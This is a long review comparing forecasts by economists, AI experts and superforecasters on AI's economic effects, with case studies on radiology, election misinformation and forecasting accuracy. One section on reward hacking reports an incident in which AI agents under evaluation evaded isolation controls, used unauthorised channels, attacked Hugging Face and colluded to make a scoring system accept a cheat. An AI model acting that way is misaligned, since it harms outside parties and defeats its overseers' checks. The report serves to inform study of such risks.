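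There is little evidence on whether views vary by field. The UCL team compared men with women and companies with universities, but published no comparison of disciplines. Only Bao tested research field directly, and she didn't survey social scientists who had never published on AI. Field found a larger difference between AI safety researchers and other academics. On a five-point scale of agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, the safety researchers averaged 1.57 and the others 3.27. His safety group was tiny, but the gap is consistent with the account of the AI safety community by Shazeda Ahmed and co-authors. A better test of differences between fields would put the UCL question and the AI Impacts question to random samples of computer scientists, labour economists and political scientists in the same month.

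Even that test would show only what each group believes. If 7% of AI researchers name jobs as their greatest worry and 20% of economists do, either group could be closer to the truth. Response rates below 10% also leave some doubt about what the rest of the field believes. The Delphi panel's estimates come closest to checkable predictions, because they cover a period that ends in September 2030. However, its members had no record as forecasters, and by then people may well disagree about whether AI caused a particular loss of $100 billion.

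## Forecasts by economists and AI experts compared

Most surveys about AI don't separate forecasts of what the technology will be able to do from forecasts of its effects. Suppose one forecaster sees a 50% chance of very capable AI, which would raise economic growth from 2% a year to 4%. Another sees only a 10% chance, but thinks growth would then rise to 12%. Both expect growth of 3% on average. A survey that asked only for their overall growth forecasts would miss their disagreement about both the technology and its effect on the economy.

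Researchers can separate the two by describing several scenarios for AI and asking how likely each one is. They then ask for a conditional forecast, which is a forecast of an outcome on the assumption that a stated scenario comes true. The overall, or unconditional, forecast is an average of the conditional ones, weighted by probability:

$$E[Y]=\sum_s P(s)\,E[Y\mid s]$$

Here *Y* is the outcome, such as growth, and *s* is a scenario. The capability question is about *P(s)*, the probability of each scenario, and the effect question is about *E[Y | s]*, the outcome forecast if that scenario occurs.

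### Who took part

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) applied this method to the US economy in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, with a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. They found economists through publications, conferences and leading economics departments, research and engineering staff through AI companies, and policy researchers through American think tanks. They contacted 4,866 experts, of whom 147 (3%) completed the survey. After checking qualifications, they kept 69 economists, 27 people from the AI industry and 25 from AI policy, and they usually combine the last two groups as 52 "AI experts". They also surveyed 401 members of the public and 38 superforecasters, people whose forecasts in tournaments have been unusually accurate.

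The survey took eight hours on average, which probably discouraged busy people, and the experts received $100 an hour. The economists who took part were younger, less cited and more often European than those invited, and only two came from a list of well-known economists that included Nobel laureates. Karger and colleagues reweighted the economists' answers by experience and continent to correct for some of these differences.

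### What they expect of AI

Participants divided 100% between three scenarios for AI in 2030:

- **Slow progress:** AI is a capable assistant. It can write a literature review as well as a good doctoral student and do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate progress:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, laboratories run partly by AI make rapid advances in solar cells, and robotaxis can drive wherever people can.
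- **Rapid progress:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It outperforms all freelance programmers, paralegals and customer service agents, and compresses years of research into months or days.

The researchers told participants that the scenarios described what AI could do, not how widely people used it, because regulation or social norms might delay the use of a working system. A capability counted only if AI could do the task as cheaply and reliably as a person.

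| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| AI experts | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| Superforecasters | 40.5% | 46% | 10% |
| Public | 30% | 45% | 19% |

These are medians, so the rows need not add up to 100%. On average, economists gave the rapid scenario a probability of 14.0%, superforecasters 12.6% and the public 18.1%. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute summary written by some of the people who ran the study, adds the average probabilities of moderate and rapid progress. The total was 61% for economists, 62% for AI experts, 55% for superforecasters and 59% for the public.

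The economists in the survey expected about as much AI progress as the AI experts did, so underestimating that progress doesn't seem to explain why economists are calm about AI. Both groups may expect more progress now, because the survey closed before Anthropic reported how much of its own research it had automated.

### What they expect of the economy

Participants then forecast several economic outcomes, first overall and then for each scenario. The table gives the median forecasts for growth in gross domestic product (GDP) and for labour-force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. Each cell shows the overall forecast followed by the forecast under rapid progress. Growth is the annual average over the five years before the date shown.

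| Group | Growth, 2030 | Growth, 2050 | Participation, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% / 3.3% | 2.5% / 3.5% | 61.0% / 59.1% | 58.3% / 55.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% / 3.7% | 3.0% / 5.3% | 61.1% / 60.0% | 60.0% / 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% / 3.7% | 2.5% / 4.0% | 62.0% / 59.0% | 58.2% / 54.6% |
| Public | 2.4% / 3.5% | 2.8% / 4.5% | 62.0% / 60.6% | 60.0% / 57.7% |

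Economists and AI experts give almost identical overall growth forecasts for 2030, close to the recent rate of 2.4%. Their forecasts differ most for growth by 2050 under rapid progress, at 3.5% for economists and 5.3% for AI experts. An economy doubles in 20 years at 3.5% growth and in a little over 13 years at 5.3%. The American economy grew by an average of about 4% a year during the boom from 1951 to 1973, a little more than the economists forecast and well below the AI experts' figure. Growth was faster in the boom's best years, and Karger and colleagues consider even the forecasts under rapid progress to be within the range of historical experience.

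The two groups make similar forecasts of labour force participation. The rate was 62.6% in January 2025, and under rapid progress the economists expect it to fall to 55% by 2050 and the AI experts to 54%. Some of this fall would happen anyway as the population ages. To estimate AI's share, Karger and colleagues compared the economists' median forecast of 55.0% under rapid progress with their median of 59.2% under slow progress. The gap of 4.2 percentage points is equivalent to about 11 million of today's adults, which the researchers rounded down to 10 million lost jobs.

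AI experts were more pessimistic than economists about outcomes for workers. Under rapid AI progress, they expected workers' share of national output to fall to 40% by 2050, compared with the economists' 45%, and unemployment to reach 8%, compared with 6%. They also expected a slightly lower income for the median household, $95,000 compared with $100,000, even though they forecast much faster growth. Both unemployment forecasts are well below Dario Amodei's 2025 warning that AI could push the rate to between 10% and 20% within five years. The economists could expect both 6% unemployment and a large fall in labor force participation because the unemployment rate omits people who have stopped looking for work.

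Economists most often explained why such capable machines would change growth so little by saying that the technology would spread slowly and unevenly. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to noticeably raise productivity. Others expected trade wars, an ageing population and falling immigration to offset some of the gains, or pointed to shortages of energy, chips and data centres. Most of these reasons concern people and institutions, and an AI scientist's training covers few of them. However, the survey screen displayed historical data prominently, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have kept their forecasts too close to it.

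### Swapping the two groups' answers

A small calculation shows which answers separate economists from AI experts. It is only an illustration, not a result from the study. The economists' median probabilities for the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios are about 40%, 50% and 10%. The AI experts' medians, scaled up to total 100%, are about 32%, 52% and 16%. For growth in 2050, the economists' medians in the same three scenarios are 2.0%, 2.8% and 3.5%, and the AI experts' are 2.6%, 4.0% and 5.3%. Combining each set of probabilities with each set of growth forecasts gives four results:

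| | Economists' growth forecasts | AI experts' growth forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' probabilities | 2.55% | 3.57% |
| AI experts' probabilities | 2.66% | 3.76% |

If the economists adopted the AI experts' probabilities, their overall forecast would rise by about 0.1 percentage points. If they kept their own probabilities but adopted the AI experts' growth forecasts, it would rise by about 1 percentage point. Most of the difference between the groups therefore comes from what they think AI would do to the economy. The levels in the table are less reliable than the comparison because they are averages of medians, which aren't anyone's forecast. For overall growth in 2050, the table gives 3.76% for the AI experts, but their own median forecast was 3.0%.

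The scenarios describe AI in 2030, so anyone forecasting growth for 2050 must also guess how far AI will advance in the 20 years between. The AI experts may expect faster growth partly because they expect more capable AI by 2050, which would be a disagreement about capabilities. This matters much less for the 2030 forecasts. The same calculation for 2030 gives 2.4% for economists and 2.9% for AI experts, and swapping the growth forecasts still closes about four fifths of the gap.

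### Separating disagreement from uncertainty

Comparing medians leaves out disagreements within each group. To measure these, Karger and colleagues used a variance decomposition, which divides the total spread of possible outcomes into parts with different causes. They fitted a probability distribution to each person's low, middle and high forecasts. They asked for low and high values only for the overall forecast and the rapid scenario, so they combined slow and moderate progress into one scenario. They then pooled the distributions, leaving out people whose answers couldn't be made consistent.

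A growth rate drawn at random from this pool depends on which scenario occurs, which forecaster is drawn, and how uncertain that forecaster is. The table shows the shares of the decomposition's four parts for the economists.

| Source of the spread | Growth, 2030 | Growth, 2050 | Participation, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each forecaster's uncertainty about the outcome in a given scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 85.2% | 56.7% |
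| Disagreement between forecasters about the outcome in a given scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 11.6% | 39.7% |
| Each forecaster's uncertainty about which scenario will occur | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement between forecasters about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The second row measures disagreement about effects, and the fourth measures disagreement about capabilities. For growth in 2030, effects account for 16.1% of the spread and capabilities for 0.3%, so about 98% of the disagreement is about effects. Uncertainty accounts for much more of the spread than either kind of disagreement. The typical economist gave a range of 1% to 7% for growth in 2050 under rapid progress, with a one-in-five chance that growth would fall outside it.

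The method can also produce a different result, as Karger and colleagues show with an invented example of two forecasters. Forecaster A gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. Forecaster B gives it a 10% chance and expects growth of 6% and 2.4%. Their disagreement about probabilities accounts for 11% of the total spread, and their disagreement about effects for 3%.

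The difference comes from how much the scenarios matter for growth. The fourth part of the decomposition works out as

$$\operatorname{Var}(p_i)\,(m_R-m_{SM})^2$$

where *pᵢ* is the probability that forecaster *i* gives to rapid progress, *m_R* is the pooled average growth forecast under rapid progress and *m_SM* is the same average for the combined slow and moderate scenario. In the invented example, the two averages are more than 5 points apart. The real economists differed considerably over the chance of rapid progress, with a quarter giving it 6.7% or less and another quarter 20% or more. But they expected rapid progress to add only about a point to growth in 2030, so it hardly matters for their forecasts which of them is right about the machines.

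Combining the slow and moderate scenarios could hide some disagreement about capabilities. If one economist expects slow progress and another expects moderate progress, the method counts the difference in their growth forecasts as a disagreement about effects. A rough check suggests this is not a large problem. The economists' median growth forecasts for 2030 were 2.0% under slow progress and 2.6% under moderate progress. Even if half of them had been certain of slow progress and half of moderate progress, the 0.6-point gap would account for only about 4% of the total spread, far less than the 16.1% in the table.

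Another limit Karger and colleagues mention is that two people could both imagine "rapid progress" but picture different machines, perhaps one with excellent robots and one without. They think this matters little because participants who departed from the description usually did so in the same direction, expecting faster progress in cognitive tasks and slower progress in robotics. They also capped growth at 10% when calculating the spread, although some AI experts forecast considerably more. The cap reduces the influence of forecasters who think advanced AI would transform the economy.

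### Cunningham's opposing view

Before this study, the economist Tom Cunningham had reached the opposite conclusion. His *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) compares 14 published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth, which range from 0.07 to 30 percentage points. According to Karger and colleagues, he concluded that "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." He thinks the forecasters differ mainly over how fast AI's capabilities will improve, and much less over its current impact, how quickly it will spread or how well its services can replace human ones.

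Two forecasts on his list show why this view is appealing. Daron Acemoglu assumes that 20% of tasks in the American economy are exposed to AI and that firms can profitably automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. He calculates that productivity would rise by no more than 0.71% over the decade. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh model a scenario in which AI can do every task within 20 years. Growth reaches 18% a year and wages fall by about 85%. Both forecasts come from economists, so a difference between economics and computer science can't explain the gap.

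Assumptions about AI's capabilities explain only part of the gap between the forecasts. Acemoglu's 20% mainly reflects what AI can do, but his 23% reflects whether automation is profitable. If every task in his calculation were automated, the same arithmetic would give a gain of about 15% over ten years, or 1.4% a year, which is still far below 18%. His formula is an approximation for small changes, though, and becomes unreliable for a change this large. Much of the remaining gap comes from how the models treat the economy. In Korinek and Suh's model, growth takes off because plentiful machines replace scarce workers, whereas Acemoglu adds up cost savings task by task.

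Economists and AI optimists also disagree about bottlenecks. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces much of the split to "weak links", the economists' term for steps in production that hold back everything else. If AI designs a new drug in a day but clinical trials still take six years, the drug arrives only slightly sooner. The essay cites work by the economists Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which output is 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might be detectable only after 2100. How much these steps limit growth is a question about the economy, although more capable AI could remove some of them.

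Another difference is that Cunningham collected published estimates, while Karger and colleagues asked people what they believed. Many of the published estimates are results from models, and the person who built a model may not believe its result. The 30-point figure on Cunningham's list comes from a model by the research organisation Epoch AI, but its lead author, Ege Erdil, has said he doesn't personally expect US growth to average 30% over the next ten years. Few of the economists Karger's team surveyed expected anything close to explosive growth under any scenario. The team concedes that its sample may miss the most extreme views in the industry.

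Both could therefore be right about different groups. The probability that highly capable AI arrives is very important when one person expects it to raise growth to 18% and another thinks it won't arrive, but not among economists who think that even highly capable AI would raise growth by only one percentage point. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) traces the range of published forecasts to three assumptions and argues that evidence can already test what each one predicts. Testing those predictions may be more useful than asking which discipline the forecasters belong to.

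### Differences between groups and within them

These results support both sides in the dispute about AI scientists. The experts disagree mostly about how the economy would respond to capable AI, which is a question for social science. Knowing more about neural networks would do little to resolve it. This supports LeCun's advice to listen to economists about jobs.

Economists also disagree with one another on this. Karger and colleagues found that differences between groups were generally small compared with differences within them. For growth under rapid progress in 2050, the middle half of the economists' forecasts ran from 3.0% to 4.5%, and the middle half of the AI experts' ran from 3.1% to 10.0%. A quarter of the AI experts therefore forecast 3.1% or less, below the economists' median of 3.5%, so a forecaster's profession is a poor guide to their forecast. The 1.8-point gap between the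 two medians isn't negligible, though, since it is wider than the range of the middle half of the economists' forecasts.

The groups also represent the two sides imperfectly. The 27 people from industry worked in research or engineering, so most are probably AI scientists, but a think-tank researcher who studies AI policy may have trained in law or political science. A follow-up in February 2026 included more AI scientists. The researchers gave a shorter version of the survey to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose members answer questions about AI every month. Its 231 experts included 51 computer scientists and 54 economists, most of whom study AI.

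The computer scientists thought rapid progress slightly less likely than the economists did, giving it a median probability of 15% compared with 20%. But they expected considerably faster growth if it happened, forecasting 5.0% by 2030 and 5.5% by 2050, compared with the economists' 3.0% and 4.0%. We would expect the opposite pattern if AI scientists were alarmed or excited simply because they could see further ahead in their own field. This difference is the clearest sign in these surveys that people's discipline is related to how they judge AI's effects, but it can't show which group judges them better. The computer scientists also varied widely among themselves, with the middle half of their forecasts for 2030 ranging from 3.5% to 9.3%.

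Economists can't represent all of social science either. Growth and participation are economists' measures, and the survey did not ask about elections, courts or trust. It did ask about average life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10. The economists expected 6.5 in 2050 under rapid progress and 6.7 under slow progress, so they apparently believed that machines surpassing people at most tasks would hardly affect life satisfaction. Psychologists or sociologists might have answered differently, since they study what work means to people apart from income.

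Economists and the public made fairly similar overall forecasts for growth and participation, but only 13.7% of economists supported a federal job guarantee, compared with 57.1% of the public. Part of that gap may come from different beliefs about what a job guarantee would do, but part probably comes from different values.

### The 2022 tournament

An earlier exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, tested whether experts and superforecasters could settle a disagreement about AI by discussing it. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the tournament recruited about 170 people, half of them superforecasters and half specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. It included 59 questions about long-run risks to humanity.

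Participants first made forecasts alone. The organisers then put superforecasters and specialists in separate online groups, and later merged each group of superforecasters with a group of specialists. Members debated and could revise their individual forecasts. They typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, and the organisers offered incentives for taking it seriously.

After months of discussion that did little to bring the two groups closer, the median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at about 0.4%. This gap is proportionally much larger than any between groups in the economic survey. One possible reason is that there is no historical data on human extinction to start from, whereas everyone forecasting growth saw the same chart.

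The superforecasters had a better record in forecasting tournaments than the specialists, but that record came from short-term questions. It may not carry over to events decades away, just as skill in computing may not carry over to labour economics. Participants in the tournament also estimated the risk of extinction directly, so the headline numbers can't show how much of the gap came from different expectations about AI's capabilities and how much from different views of how people would respond.

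A later project paired experts who were worried about AI with sceptical experts to work through their disagreement over several months. According to *Why They Disagree* (2025), this too "yielded little convergence". The same study examined arguments from the Lex Fridman podcast about AI and extinction, jobs and human relationships. It found that the two sides differed mostly over causes, predictions and what intelligence and control are, and less over morals. That fits the economic survey, although podcast guests are not a random sample and may not give all their reasons in public.

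If the disagreement is mainly about facts, researchers could settle some of it by comparing forecasts with outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to check whose economic forecasts were most accurate, including whether AI experts did better than economists. The first forecasts run to 2030, so nobody yet knows whether economists judge AI's effects better than anyone else. Even then, researchers will be able to check the conditional forecasts only for the scenario that occurs. If AI progress is slow, they won't be able to check whether rapid progress would have brought growth of 3.3% or 5%.

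## Past predictions checked against what happened

Nobody can yet check the forecasts for 2030, but the deadlines have passed for older predictions about AI and for many that social scientists made about other subjects. A fair test of both compares what each person predicted, and by when, with what happened. If a prediction about AI failed, it also matters whether the person misjudged what AI could do (a capability error) or how people and institutions would respond (an effect error).

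### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a machine-learning conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he called it "completely obvious" that AI would do the same tasks better than humans within five years, or ten at most. In the forum thread *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton*, a commenter paraphrases him as adding that there were already plenty of radiologists. The ten-year deadline ends in late 2026, though critics often give his deadline as five years.

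The economist Christoph Herpfer told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years. The Mayo Clinic in Rochester, Minnesota, had 55% more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. Hospitals also seem to want more radiologists than they can find. In May 2026 a recruiting platform counted 7,469 vacancies, 1,470 of them open for more than 60 days. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year.

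Meanwhile, AI tools for radiology multiplied. In *This job has become the ultimate case study*, Eadicicco (2026) reported that 1,041 of the 1,357 AI-enabled medical devices approved in the United States were for radiology. Approvals don't show how many hospitals use a device or how often. The specialists she interviewed said that radiologists use AI to decide which scans are urgent, improve image quality and help summarise reports, and that doctors still make the diagnoses.

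The economist Joshua Gans, who was present in 2016, thinks Hinton had the expertise to predict that AI would take over diagnosis, but not to advise that we stop training radiologists. The distinction is useful, but the prediction has not held up well either. Most radiology models detect one condition in one type of image, so a model that finds lung nodules won't detect a broken rib. A radiologist would need dozens of models to cover a modest part of a day's work, and for many conditions there are too few reliably labelled images to train one. Hinton was therefore wrong about AI's capabilities, at least about their timing, as well as its effects.

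The effect error would have remained even if the machines had arrived on schedule, because diagnosis takes up only about a third of a radiologist's time. The rest goes on supervising scans, talking to other doctors and patients, teaching, and changing how staff carry out a scan. A simple calculation, which is only an illustration, shows how this limits job losses. Let *s* be the share of working time spent on reading images, *a* the share of that reading time that AI saves, and *D* the number of cases compared with before. If the other tasks grow in line with the number of cases, the number of radiologists needed, compared with before, is

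$$N = D(1 - sa)$$

If *s* is one third and the number of cases stays the same, AI that did all the reading would remove a third of the jobs. But caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI had made scans cheaper and faster to produce. With that growth, hospitals would need about 4% more radiologists than before if AI halved reading time, and only 17% fewer if it did all the reading.

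Law and insurance also make full automation harder. Medicare and Medicaid, the American public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Developers who retrain an approved model have to seek approval again. Insurers are reluctant to cover diagnosis without a doctor because a faulty model could repeat its mistake on many patients before anyone noticed, which Gans considers a real risk.

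A hospital manager could have listed most of these obstacles in 2016, but an economist could have missed them too. Gans admits that he found Hinton's argument compelling at the time, and says that nobody on stage objected. He and his co-authors became more doubtful after researching what radiologists do. In their book *Prediction Machines*, they named five roles that humans would keep in the short and medium term, such as choosing which images to take and overruling the machine. Their forecast was better than Hinton's, but it was also much harder to get wrong, because the passage gave no date or number of jobs and left open whether radiologists would fill those roles.

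Hinton corrected himself in May 2025. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that he said he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about timing but not direction. He now expects radiologists and AI to work together. The correction is reasonable, but he gave no new date, so nobody can check whether he was wrong only about timing. It also doesn't justify his advice, because more efficient image analysis was never a good enough reason to close training programmes. As The Decoder points out, patients could have suffered badly if hospitals had listened. Training a radiologist often takes five or six years, so hospitals couldn't have replaced the missing radiologists quickly.

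The survival of radiologists is weaker evidence about other jobs than Gans suggests. He finds it reassuring because radiology looked especially easy to automate, but programmers and illustrators don't need a licence, and no public insurer requires one of them to check the final product. Herpfer is more careful, arguing that most jobs are reasonably safe in the medium run unless AI becomes able to do every task in them. Whether AI will become able to do so is a question about its capabilities.

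### AI disinformation and the 2024 elections

Several kinds of people warned that AI would disrupt the 2024 elections. Hinton told the New York Times in May 2023 that he feared the internet would fill with fake images and text until ordinary people couldn't tell what was true. That month Sam Altman told a US Senate committee that AI's power to persuade and spread disinformation was among his greatest concerns, with an election coming the next year. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. The ranking was based on a survey of about 1,500 people from business, government, universities and elsewhere, most of whom were not AI scientists. Axios' *How AI will turbocharge misinformation* (2023) reported that "many experts and researchers" expected a "near-certain rise in misinformation".

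These warnings had a clear deadline but usually no clear threshold for judging them correct. Many speakers moved from a rise in fake material to a changed election result without explaining why one would lead to the other.

A year before the American vote, the social scientists Simon, Altay and Mercier questioned that step in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), which drew on research in communication, cognitive science and political science to argue that the fears were "overblown". They considered three ways AI might make things worse. It might produce more misinformation, but there was already far more than anyone could read, and most people see little of it because they don't look for it. It might produce more convincing fakes, but a crude fake or a real photograph with a false caption already works on people who want to believe it. It might tailor messages to each voter, but there was little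 evidence that tailoring makes political messages much more persuasive, and a tailored message still has to reach the voter. According to the Oxford Internet Institute, where Simon worked, they said they wanted to add "some healthy scepticism" to the debate, not close it.

Not all social scientists dismissed the danger. Before the US election, a research review published by Brookings, a Washington think tank, agreed that many of the fears were overblown but argued that AI might still change the media in ways that caused real harm.

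After the votes, Simon and Altay (2025) concluded in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that the predicted large effects did not happen and that traditional sources of influence mattered much more. Both had written the 2023 argument with a third author, so they were assessing their own forecast. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan provided a more independent check in December 2024. They examined 78 uses of AI in that year's elections and found that about half were not meant to deceive anyone, such as a candidate's use of AI to translate a speech. Most of the deceptive ones could have been made cheaply without AI.

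Neither study can show that AI changed no votes. Researchers can count only the fakes that people noticed, which may leave out well-made ones, and an effect of half a percentage point could decide a close race but would be very hard to detect. Some of the calm may also be due to the warnings themselves, because technology companies and election officials prepared for AI fakes. Still, if Simon, Altay and Mercier are right that the demand for misinformation limits its influence, most of the predicted effect would not have appeared even if nobody had prepared.

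AI could by then produce convincing images, voices and text for very little money, so the warnings were largely right about capability, but as far as anyone can measure, they were wrong about the size of the effect. Later elections could be different, because AI systems have improved since 2024 and some have proved persuasive in experiments.

### Reward hacking and the attack on Hugging Face

AI scientists' warning about reward hacking, a problem much closer to their own field, has proved more accurate. Reward hacking happens when an AI system scores well on the measure its developers use without doing what they wanted. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues described the problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). A cleaning robot that loses points for every mess it sees, for instance, could keep a perfect score by switching off its camera. The same year, OpenAI described a system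 that learned to play a boat-racing game by circling a lagoon and repeatedly hitting the same targets. It never finished the race but outscored human players.

Reward hacking clearly happened in games, but critics called it speculative to claim that capable agents would also break out of the limits people had set for them. In 2015 the computer scientist Andrew Ng compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

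In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models when its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet, communicated through unauthorised channels, and acted in ways "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". OpenAI's own research infrastructure was partly compromised too. Two people from METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents coordinated the attack over several days. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote in a summary of the report that the agents had found a way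 to cheat in the evaluation and then worked together to make the scoring system accept it.

This incident closely matches reward hacking, on a scale that few people outside AI safety had taken seriously. By the standard used for Hinton's forecast, though, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was only a partial success, because it gave no date and so could not be proved wrong. It also described a type of fault rather than predicting an event like this one. Even one of the investigators, a specialist, was surprised, and called the incident "absolutely wild" on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

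OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards and was asking them to find and exploit security flaws, so attacking a company departed less from their instructions than it would have for an accounting program. The public evidence comes from OpenAI and from organisations whose staff already considered such risks serious. METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, but METR had only three people and six days. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything.

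Part of the failure was human. OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report, as summarised in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), that it had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs of models exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. Researchers who study accidents in organisations would find this familiar, since disasters often follow smaller incidents that nobody acted on. AI scientists had correctly described how the agents might behave, but explaining why staff did not respond in time is at least as much a task for social science. The incident is weak evidence for the much larger claim that AI will cause human extinction.

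### How well social scientists forecast

The best-known test of political experts is Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Tetlock, a psychologist, recruited 284 people who earned their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. From the 1980s to 2003 he collected tens of thousands of their forecasts. They typically assigned probabilities to three possible outcomes, such as whether a country's political freedom would increase, decrease or stay about the same.

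On average the experts did little better than someone who gave every outcome the same probability, and worse than simple rules such as "recent trends will continue". They did hardly any better in their own specialism than well-informed people from other fields, though both groups did better than undergraduates who had read only a short briefing. How people thought mattered more than whether they were specialists. Those who drew on many ideas and changed their minds readily were more accurate than those who explained everything with one big theory. Experts whom the media often consulted tended to do worse than less famous ones.

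Tetlock's questions were mostly about political and economic events, which may be unusually hard to predict. Social scientists might do better on slower changes in attitudes and wellbeing. The psychologist Igor Grossmann became interested in this during the Covid-19 pandemic, when psychologists made predictions in the media about social change, often outside their expertise (PsyPost, 2023). He helped organise two forecasting tournaments, whose results are in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* by the Forecasting Collaborative (2023).

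Teams of researchers forecast up to 12 monthly measures of American life, including life satisfaction, support for each main party, political polarisation, and racial and gender bias. In May 2020, 86 teams received data going back to January 2017 and predicted the next 12 months. In the second tournament, that November, 120 teams received newer data and predicted six months. The organisers compared errors across these very different measures with a score called the mean absolute scaled error:

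$$\text{MASE}=\frac{\text{average size of the forecast errors}}{\text{average monthly change in the earlier data}}$$

A score of 1 means the forecasts missed by about as much as the measure had typically changed from one month to the next. In the first tournament, the teams' average scores ranged from 1.04 for openly stated gender bias to 5.92 for a test of unconscious bias against African Americans.

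The organisers then compared the teams with three simple statistical methods: the historical average, a straight-line trend, and a random walk, which starts from the latest value and adds changes drawn from the past. The teams clearly beat all three on only one of the 12 measures in the first tournament, and on five in the second. They did significantly better than 802 members of the public on four measures and no better on the other eight. The pandemic and the protests after the murder of George Floyd made that year very hard to predict, but the simple methods used no advance information about those events either.

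Teams with a member who had published on the subject were more accurate, which supports the idea that people should be careful outside their field. But this explained less than 1% of the differences in accuracy. Experience in forecasting tournaments also helped slightly, and simpler statistical models did better than complicated ones. About half the teams used no statistical model and relied on theory or intuition. In the first tournament, teams that used data were more accurate than the public, but teams that relied on theory or intuition were not. A team's confidence was unrelated to its accuracy.

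One explanation for such results is that social scientists use poor methods and that people trained in machine learning would do better. The Fragile Families Challenge, described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik et al., 2020), tested something close to this. It used data from a study that had followed more than 4,000 American families since a child's birth around 2000. Teams received thousands of facts about each family up to the child's ninth birthday and had to predict six outcomes at age 15, such as school grades, eviction and whether a parent had lost a job. The organisers withheld the outcomes for half the families to test the predictions.

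The 160 teams included social scientists and data scientists, and many used machine learning. On a scale where 0 means no better than guessing the average and 1 is perfect, the best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. They were barely better than a simple regression that used four facts about each family. This counts against both professions, because social scientists had studied these families for years without finding what determined how their lives turned out, and data scientists with better algorithms didn't find it either. The causes may be missing from the data, or many of them may be due to chance.

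### Forecasts of AI progress

AI experts' forecasts about AI itself should be a fairer test of their skill, since training in computing is most relevant to predicting what AI will be able to do. The 2022 tournament in which AI specialists and superforecasters disagreed widely about extinction also included questions about nearer events, and 38 of its questions now have answers. Four of these were about AI's performance on difficult tests. The table, based on the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group gave to the results AI achieved.

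| Test | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems in mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Specialists underestimated progress, but superforecasters underestimated it considerably more. The four results should not count as four separate mistakes, because anyone who expected language models to improve slowly was likely to be wrong about all of them. Across all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both groups underestimated progress in AI but were far too optimistic about green hydrogen, which cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. Superforecasters had expected $4.50 and specialists $3.50.

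A newer set of forecasts from the same institute went wrong more quickly. In late 2025, its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel predicted how well the best AI model would do on very hard programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, while 14% would have meant about two, so a difference of about three problems produced the four-year error. The reader added that earlier models had already solved three of the 15 between them.

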